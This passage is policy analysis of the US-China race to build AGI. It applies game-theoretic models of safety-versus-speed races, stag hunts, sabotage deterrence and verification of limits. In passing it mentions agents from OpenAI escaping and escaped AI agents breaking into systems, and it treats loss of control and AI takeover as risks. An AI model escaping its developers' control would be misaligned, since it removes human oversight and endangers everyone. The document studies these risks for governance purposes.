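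AI has the same problem. The United States restricts chip exports to protect its lead, China sees the restrictions as an attempt to contain it, and Huawei responds by building enormous clusters of its own chips. American officials can then cite those clusters as a reason to tighten controls.

Good intentions don't solve the dilemma, partly because they may not last. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, or even their own future selves. Even if Beijing fully trusted a promise from Trump, it couldn't be sure the next president would keep it.

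The dilemma comes mainly from the fear of being exploited, which means cooperating while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. American officials disagreed about which position the United States was in when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The belief that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage is so dangerous because it makes every state behave like one that could not survive being cheated. It can have this effect even if it is false, because leaders act on how vulnerable they feel.

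Leaders make the dilemma worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country with no plans for aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that it had none, and quoted the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, if the Soviets objected to the treaty, they must be planning aggression. An American who sincerely fears losing control of AI could make the same mistake. After reading in *China Daily* that a slowdown is a ploy, they could conclude that only a country bent on racing would say so.

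A state can also mistake an aggressive rival for a frightened one. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma well, and Jervis thinks this helped persuade them that Hitler was an insecure man with limited grievances. The theory explains how two frightened states can come to look aggressive to each other, but neither state can use it to determine whether its rival is only frightened.

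According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for a spy to exploit.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Jervis was writing about arms that threaten other countries. AGI could also destroy the country that builds it, which ought to make governments more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of competing teams, which could be companies or states, to find out how much more careful this danger would make them. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks.

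Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with *s* = 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

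Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the rival accepts defeat, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works and nothing when it doesn't, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the rival has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

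*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that wants to win can't let its safety rise above *D*/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, so its safety is exactly *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

Suppose *D* is 0.1, *e* is 0.5 and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6. The rival would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and nearly 0.5 by overtaking, so it cuts its safety to just under 0.5. The leader cuts a little to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and they continue until the leader's safety is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.1. At that point the rival would get 0.1 whether or not it overtook, so it stops, and the leader wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

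In this example, if enmity were 1, the leader's safety would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster 90 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 would hardly help, but cutting it to 0.1 would raise safety to 1 and eliminate the chance of disaster.

A lead of 0.1 is a tenth of the time full safety would take, so *D* depends on both how far ahead the leader is and how long full safety takes. The table assumes an American lead of six months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate, and shows how safe the leader's AGI would be under several invented estimates of how long full safety would take.

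| Time needed for full safety | *D* | Safety if *e* = 1 | Safety if *e* = 0.5 | Safety if *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

People who think alignment is nearly solved can reasonably believe that a six-month lead gives the United States time to be careful, but the same lead should be little comfort to people who think alignment will take many years.

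### Why the leader's own caution hardly matters

*D*/*e* doesn't depend on how much the leader wants to be safe. The leader can add safety only up to the point where the rival would overtake it, so the *e* that limits the leader is the rival's. Armstrong and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they give every team the same enmity, but it follows if enmity can differ between teams.

In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader would race even if it didn't care who won and wanted only to avoid disaster. The rival's enmity is still 0.5. If the leader races, it wins with safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it is more careful, the rival wins with safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. Many people at American AI companies justify their work with roughly this argument.

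The result depends on both sides choosing at the same time. If the leader could withdraw first, publicly and permanently, the rival would have nobody left to beat and could make its AI completely safe. A leader that cared only about avoiding disaster should then withdraw. Even a leader with enmity of 0.5 would do better by withdrawing, since it would get 0.5 from its rival's safe success and only 0.2 from racing. But Washington couldn't easily convince Beijing that it had given up AGI forever, and it would have to trust Beijing to use the extra time for safety. Other countries might also take America's place in the race.

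The rival's fear of disaster matters much more than the leader's. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster, so it falls when someone comes to see disaster as worse, even if they dislike the rival as much as ever. If Chinese leaders decided that losing control of AI would be far worse than an American victory, American laboratories would have more room to be careful. By this logic, it was bad for the United States that Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 dismissed loss of control as academic. The United States could benefit from showing China what went wrong when OpenAI's agents escaped, even if the details were embarrassing.

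### More teams and more information

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, capability determines who wins, but if it is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose that one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that is less likely to win loses less by making its AI riskier.

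Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to skimp on safety to get ahead of each other. Teams that don't know their own capabilities or their rivals' have neither reason.

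Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. But the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The United States and China cannot be in that position, because both can read benchmark scores and know they are among the leaders.

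### When luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Real research is less predictable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win sometimes and found that this changes the advice about secrecy.

They use a number, *m*, for how decisive the race is. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the probability that the first one wins is

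exp(*mk*₁) ÷ (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

When *m* is 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning, regardless of its score. A state that leads by 0.1 in score wins about 62 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and about 99 percent when *m* is 50. As *m* grows very large, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, as in the earlier model.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the technology matures and researchers learn which steps lead to success. If that is right, governments will be most tempted to cut corners near the end, when the systems are most powerful. A government that wrongly believes it can build AGI by following a known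 recipe will also behave as if the race were decisive.

Sharing information about progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to take risks and the leader has less need to hurry. If they learn that they are close, both may take more risks. In one example with high enmity, sharing information made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believes it is behind may rush, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1950s.

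If Washington and Beijing used their talks to exchange test results as well as testing methods, each would learn more about how close the other is to building AGI. That would probably help if AGI is still a long way off and nobody knows how to build it. It would be riskier if both sides thought one more large training run would be enough to produce AGI. A shared understanding of the danger might still be worth that risk, since it could lower enmity.

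The model also covers accidents by the side that loses the race. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a trailing laboratory's AI could also escape during a test. When both sides can cause a disaster, each benefits less from its own caution because it remains exposed to the other's mistakes, so both choose less safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider democracies and autocracies. They assume that democracies care more about avoiding disasters, partly because democracies tend to take greater care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy that cuts corners than it would against another democracy. Because they assume the difference between the two kinds of government, their result is not evidence that China would be less careful. In the same model, a careful China would cut corners if the United States were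 the reckless side.

### Spending safety on speed

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that better safety research can increase the danger. In a reaction known as risk compensation, states with safer technology may deploy more powerful versions of it, just as drivers with better brakes may go faster.

In one model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race, but also makes a shared disaster more likely. A state that waits can learn more, but its rival may win in the meantime.

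In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can hold off. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. But if the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. A research advance that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore give both states a reason to stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster in this example would rise from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

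This argument shows that small improvements in safety don't always reduce risk, but it is a weak case against safety research. Once states are already deploying their most powerful systems, making those systems safer reduces the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that states reach this point sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states will deploy dangerous systems anyway. A large improvement can also reduce risk where a small one would increase it. If the United States and China are already rushing, sharing safety research between them is more likely to help than sharing it between friendly countries that are prepared to wait.

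Stafford and colleagues also find that a laggard can be more reckless than an equal if it has high enmity and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety. A state that catches up can achieve the same performance more safely, with technology it understands better. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, so the dangerous laggard is one close enough to win by taking risks but too far behind to expect to win otherwise.

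China could be in that position, because its models are only months behind but its shortage of computing power makes it hard to take the lead. However, gambling would work only if an inferior system could win the race. That is easier to imagine for a cyberweapon than for AGI, where a slightly weaker model might be useless for gaining a decisive advantage. If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it may also rush to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

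This finding doesn't show that Washington should help China catch up, as Stafford and colleagues warn. They would rather reduce enmity, the only change that never increases the risk in their model. They also focus on the safest outcome the two states could reach in each situation, and real governments may do worse.

### Three ways to lose the race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that a country that races to AGI risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of what it builds. States faced the first two risks in earlier arms races, but not the risk that the weapon itself might take over.

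Being overtaken is the simplest of these dangers. An American decision to race could persuade China to race as well, and America might not win. War could start in several ways. States might hand more nuclear decisions to machines to save time, or misjudge the balance of power because AI is much harder to count than missiles. A state that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might attack before the gap became permanent. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. Those leaders would also be careless about losing control of AI, for the same reason.

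A race could cause loss of control by leaving less time for alignment and drawing money and researchers away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for rival states to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. If several states or companies each decide for themselves what is safe, the most optimistic will go ahead first. Everyone else then bears the consequences, even if most of them judged the risk correctly.

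To show how far governments might go, Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang. The three recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The quoted passage offers no evidence that any official has knowingly accepted such a risk.

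The prediction is plausible, however, because an official would not need to be a fanatic to accept those odds. Suppose that a government can either win with a risky AI or let its rival win with a perfectly safe one. Under the payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice*, it gets 1 minus the risk if it wins and 1 − *e* if it gives way, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. It should therefore accept any risk smaller than *e*. An official who thought a Chinese or American victory was only a fifth as bad as a global catastrophe would accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If the rival's AI were also risky, the official would accept even more risk. Someone who thought the rival's victory was worse than a global catastrophe would have an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of their model.

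Some people use the danger of misalignment as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The formula *D*/*e* partly supports him, because a larger lead allows more safety. But his plan works only if the lead grows faster than the rival's enmity. If an American sprint doubled both the lead and Chinese enmity, the leader's safety would not change. If China sprinted too and the lead stayed the same while enmity rose, safety would get worse.

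Rendall and colleagues add that a government with a lead might not use it to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. These are strong objections to Aschenbrenner's plan, but they don't show what a careful government should do if its rival is already racing.

They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and little sign of such an effort in China's public statements or conduct. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as saying that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. His claim fits the evidence on the Chinese state fairly well, though some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu,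 do aim for superintelligence. This matters because if the United States races against China anyway, the security dilemma may lead China to start racing too.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first and share what it learns about alignment, as it shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But a government could still use borrowed safety methods to justify deploying a system it would otherwise have kept back, which is the danger Stafford and colleagues identified. Sharing would be safest if the methods removed most of the risk or the other side was going to deploy anyway.

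### What the models take for granted

The 90 percent chance of disaster comes from a model and is not a forecast. In the model, the winner takes everything, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and the teams choose once and cannot make a binding agreement. Whether the real situation is like that, or more like a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, depends on facts that are assumptions in the models.

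The models assume that somebody will build AGI. *Racing to the Precipice* has no payoff for both teams stopping, so it can't show whether they would prefer that. Stafford and colleagues let states wait, and in some of their examples both do, so this assumption can change the outcome.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that enough effort makes AI completely safe. If Zeng Yi is right that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence completely safe, even a leader with unlimited time would face some risk, and the safety levels of 1 in the table above are too optimistic. Leaders also have to understand the odds. Two governments that both thought the chance of disaster was 1 percent when it was really 50 percent could race without thinking they were taking a large risk, even if they were neither hostile to each other nor afraid of each other.

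Cutting safety to move faster also widens the leader's lead only if rivals can't quickly copy its progress. Chinese laboratories stay close partly by learning from American ones. If American companies cut safety, Chinese companies will have better models to copy, and the lead may barely grow. The United States would then have taken more risk for little extra security.

Finally, American and Chinese companies, rather than their governments, now decide how long to test AI systems. The argument instead treats each state as one decision-maker that sets one level of safety. These companies also compete with others in their own country, often with smaller leads than the one between the two countries. In the argument's model, more teams and narrower leads both tend to reduce safety. A government that wanted to be careful would therefore have to stop its own companies from racing each other, which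 it could do without the other government's permission.

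## When does the argument that competition forces recklessness fail?

The argument that competition forces recklessness holds only if a state does better by hurrying, so it fails if hurrying is dangerous enough to that state. A simpler game than the one in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how dangerous it has to be.

### A game of haste and care

Two equally capable states are trying to build AGI, and each chooses whether to hurry or be careful without knowing the other's choice. As before, a state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where *e* is enmity. If both are careful, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it always wins, but its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, and the probability of a catastrophe is *r*.

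| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 1 − *e*/2 | (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) |
| State hurries | 1 − *q* | (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) |

Against a careful rival, haste pays better if 1 − *q* is more than 1 − *e*/2, which simplifies to

*q* < *e*/2.

If only one state hurries, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth *e*/2 to the state, so it should accept any risk smaller than *e*/2.

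Against a hasty rival, haste pays better if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

If a state stays careful while its rival hurries, the rival wins with a risky AI. Hurrying too would give the state an even chance of winning, but would change the risk of catastrophe from *q* to *r*.

The next table shows a state's payoffs when *e* is 0.5, for three invented pairs of risks.

| Risks | Rival is careful: haste / care | Rival hurries: haste / care |
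|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.525 / 0.45 |
| *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.6 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.35 |

With risks of 0.1 and 0.3, each state does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 0.525 each, although they would have got 0.75 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean when they say that nobody can risk slowing down.

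With risks of 0.3 and 0.4, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. Two careful states have no reason to change, and neither do two hasty ones, so the outcome depends on trust. A state should be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will be, because it gains 0.05 from care if the rival is careful and loses 0.10 if the rival is hasty. If *q* were 0.4 and *r* 0.5, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

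If the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 when one state hurries and 0.6 when both do, each state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A state that saw its rival hurrying would still choose care, because hurrying too would double the risk.

### Who has to believe in the danger?

The three games have the same enmity and differ only in their risks, so beliefs about risk matter as much as values. When a state is deciding whether to exploit a careful rival, doubling its estimate of *q* has the same effect as halving its enmity. Estimates of risk may also be easier to change than enmity, because a single accident can change them in a week, while great powers rarely become friends that fast.

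But the two states may disagree about the risks. Suppose one believes they are 0.1 and 0.3, and the other believes they are 0.3 and 0.4. The optimistic state will hurry regardless. The worried state would prefer that both be careful, but it sees that its rival will hurry, so it hurries too. One optimistic state is therefore enough to cause a race. Either China or the United States could be that state, since Huawei's Eric Xu thinks people in China may feel the risks less strongly, and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

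Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave such disagreements to later work. In the game they built at the American research organisation RAND, the state that reaches AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either hurries. A careful state beats a hasty one with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. A state therefore gains by hurrying against a careful rival if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is more than *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2. When *c* is above 2, each will be careful if it trusts the other to be careful too.

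In the RAND game, haste is always the best reply to haste, because two hasty states are no more dangerous than one. The same is true in the game above if *r* equals *q*. A state would stay careful against a hasty rival only if its own haste would add a lot to the danger. Even if two hasty laboratories each had an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, *r* would be 51 percent, and haste would still be very slightly better. For caution to be the better reply, competition would also have to make each laboratory more careless than it would be alone, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

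Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Each can then threaten to hurry in every later round if the other hurries. The threat can keep both careful if they benefit more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both hurry, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still seemed far away, which is also when leaders are least likely to think they need one.

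### If nobody builds it, or one side is ahead

Enmity matters in these games because somebody always wins. If both states agreed not to build superintelligence, neither would have to fear the other's victory. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares racing with such a halt. Someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual halt to racing alone if the chance of doom is above 10 percent. For someone who thinks doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

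One reader of the post replied that superintelligence could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might value winning much more than the post assumes.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers states that differ in capability and can each pause or race. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing, luck matters little, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.

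| Leader's advantage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race |
| 0.1 | Both race |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

When the leader's advantage is 0.1, a laggard that raced alone would win 62 percent of the time, so the leader does better by racing too. When the advantage is 0.2, the laggard would win only 38 percent of the time. It still races, but the leader does better by staying careful. The chance of losing control falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent, because a disaster now requires the laggard to win and then lose control of its AGI. Nobody knows what size of advantage corresponds to a lead of six or seven months.

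Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their evidence includes opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. Some of this evidence is now weaker, since Trump revoked the order and his administration renamed the American institute. The accidents of 2026 are probably a better reason to expect fear to grow.

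### The case for racing

Supporters of racing worry most that a rival's decisive strategic advantage could be irreversible. A government with such an advantage could disarm other countries and prevent anyone from ever challenging it.

They also want time to work on safety. The figures above give some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety work, because a country that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner also wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime, which would be much harder for a country in second place.

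Slowing down might not help safety research much either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents this argument fairly. Researchers can't be sure that a method for controlling a weak model will work on a stronger one until they can study the stronger one. They also hope that advanced models will do some of the safety research.

Restraint could also fail. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also oppose racing, but in *The Manhattan Trap* they imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. If it cared only about its own survival, it would go ahead, even though it would be risking everyone else's.

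These are good reasons to want a lead, but weaker reasons to cut safety to get one, because a government can widen its lead without skipping any tests, by protecting its models from theft or restricting chip exports. Amodei takes a similar position. According to the Associated Press, he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, but also says that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". He told CBS that the longer-term aim would be a joint "speed limit" on AI progress, and that it would probably be very difficult to achieve. It would be even harder if the chip restrictions made Beijing less willing to cooperate.

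### The case against racing

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing needs four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or likely to race. They mainly dispute that AGI would give a decisive advantage and that others are racing, but they also argue that racing is a bad idea even if all four are true.

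The argument fails partly because racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. A test that shows a model is dangerous is useful only if somebody can then stop the model, and a state in a hurry is reluctant to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models. Even solving alignment would not remove the other dangers, such as a rival starting a war to stop the project.

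A decisive advantage may also be hard to get. A state with slightly better AI than its rival might not be able to dominate it, and a large lead is difficult to keep because rivals can copy or steal the technology. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only the top level can stop the most capable governments. Supporters of racing reply that AI might improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes enormous. But AI that improves that fast is also harder to control, so the leading state might not end up with the advantage.

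Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their argument with invented payoffs. Supporters of racing would give a state 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

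Only the cut from 4 to 3 removes the dilemma. A cut to 3.5 would not have been enough, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 3. Its case would have been stronger if it had counted the danger that a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. The paper does not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, on the view that the state's own restraint would make the rival less likely to race.

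Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. They accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to attack it. It might hold back if it didn't know about the project or expected to win the race. But a project this large would be hard to hide, and if China had a good chance of winning, racing would be a poor way to protect the United States.

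They add that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if that country lost control of it. This shows that losing control would be terrible, but whether a state should hurry also depends on how likely that is, and they take no position on that. A leader who agreed with them about the stakes could still choose to race, believing that the AI would almost certainly obey.

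### When talk of a race starts one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI governance researcher who traces the story that China is racing to build superintelligence mainly to Americans, argues that the story does harm even if it is false. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he thinks it creates mistrust between countries and makes cooperation harder. They add that it could come true by persuading a rival to start racing.

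The stag hunt above shows how this could happen. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 75 percent chance that Washington would be careful, just enough for Beijing to be careful too. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. If these lowered Beijing's estimate to 60 percent, hurrying would become its better choice. Americans who noticed China hurrying would then conclude that the warnings were right.

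What politicians say about a race affects the outcome only when the outcome depends on trust between the states. Whatever politicians said, both states would hurry in the prisoner's dilemma above, and neither would hurry with risks of 0.3 and 0.6. Beijing can also judge American intentions better from evidence such as the chip controls and American companies' spending on data centres than from speeches. If a rival really is racing, keeping quiet about the race won't slow the rival down.

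The claim that no race was under way was easier to defend in 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many of the best models had open weights. Since then, Alibaba has kept its flagship model closed, and Beijing has drafted controls on exporting AI. But Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that even the United States is not racing consistently. They also point out that much of the talk of a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and profit from policies that favour speed. A government should check what these companies say against other evidence before acting on it.

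### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears its rival's AGI could threaten to wreck the project instead of trying to finish first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would face covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on its data centres as a last resort. If every state expected these attacks, none would try to build superintelligence.

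The threat of sabotage could deter a state from hurrying even if the sabotage were not certain to succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gets 0.90 by hurrying alone and 0.75 by being careful. Suppose that successful sabotage would stop the hasty state and let its careful rival win safely, which leaves the hasty state with 0.5. Hurrying is then worse than being careful if sabotage has more than about a 38 percent chance of success. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war, which is the main objection to the plan.

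Cyberattacks may not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such attacks have rarely caused severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them. An advanced AI project could also use its own models to find and fix its security weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, a government would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a data centre because it had misunderstood what was happening inside.

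Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI, but they don't rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat that a rival only half believes is particularly dangerous, because the rival may go ahead and find that the threat was real. MAIM requires both governments to agree in advance that AI beyond a certain point is intolerable, and to recognise that point when they reach it, whereas nuclear deterrence began with a weapon that everyone had seen explode. The governments would also need their incident hotline, because either could mistake a break-in by escaped AI agents for the threatened sabotage.

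Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to reduce the need for huge data centres, and algorithms are hard to destroy in an attack. They still think deterrence deserves study as a way to gain time if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seems close. They consider it unclear whether the risk of nuclear escalation would be higher under MAIM or in an open race.

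Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose a less aggressive strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to hurry. But these measures would do little to protect it from an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

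### What could inspectors count?

David Sacks says that Washington could check what Moscow did during the Cold War but could not verify a Chinese slowdown. "In this case, we don’t have trust and we can’t verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press.

How much verification a limit needs depends on whether the states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat even if it were sure that its rival was complying, so a limit would need penalties as well as inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. In a stag hunt, each state only needs enough confidence that the other is complying, so Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if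 neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A state then does better on average by cooperating if the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating.

That example is generous, but less generous numbers lead to a similar conclusion. In the stag hunt above, a state had to be two-thirds confident that its rival would cooperate. Suppose Washington starts at 50 percent, and inspections would have a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating by Beijing and no chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean report would raise Washington's confidence to exactly two-thirds. If inspections caught 80 percent of cheating, it would rise to 83 percent. Sacks's objection is much stronger if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, which they may be if either government thinks the risks are low.

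Large, expensive equipment is the easiest to count. Satellites can detect the construction of a cluster with 100,000 processors, which Huawei gives as the minimum for training the best models. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number that data centres declare. A large gap would suggest a hidden cluster, as would a power station supplying far more electricity than its known customers could use.

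Chips are harder to count when they are in another country. A limit that covered only Chinese territory would miss much of the work that Chinese laboratories do on Nvidia chips abroad. The records would also omit chips that smugglers had already moved. But the owners of foreign data centres know who rents their machines, and the US government has more influence over many of these owners than over a company in China.

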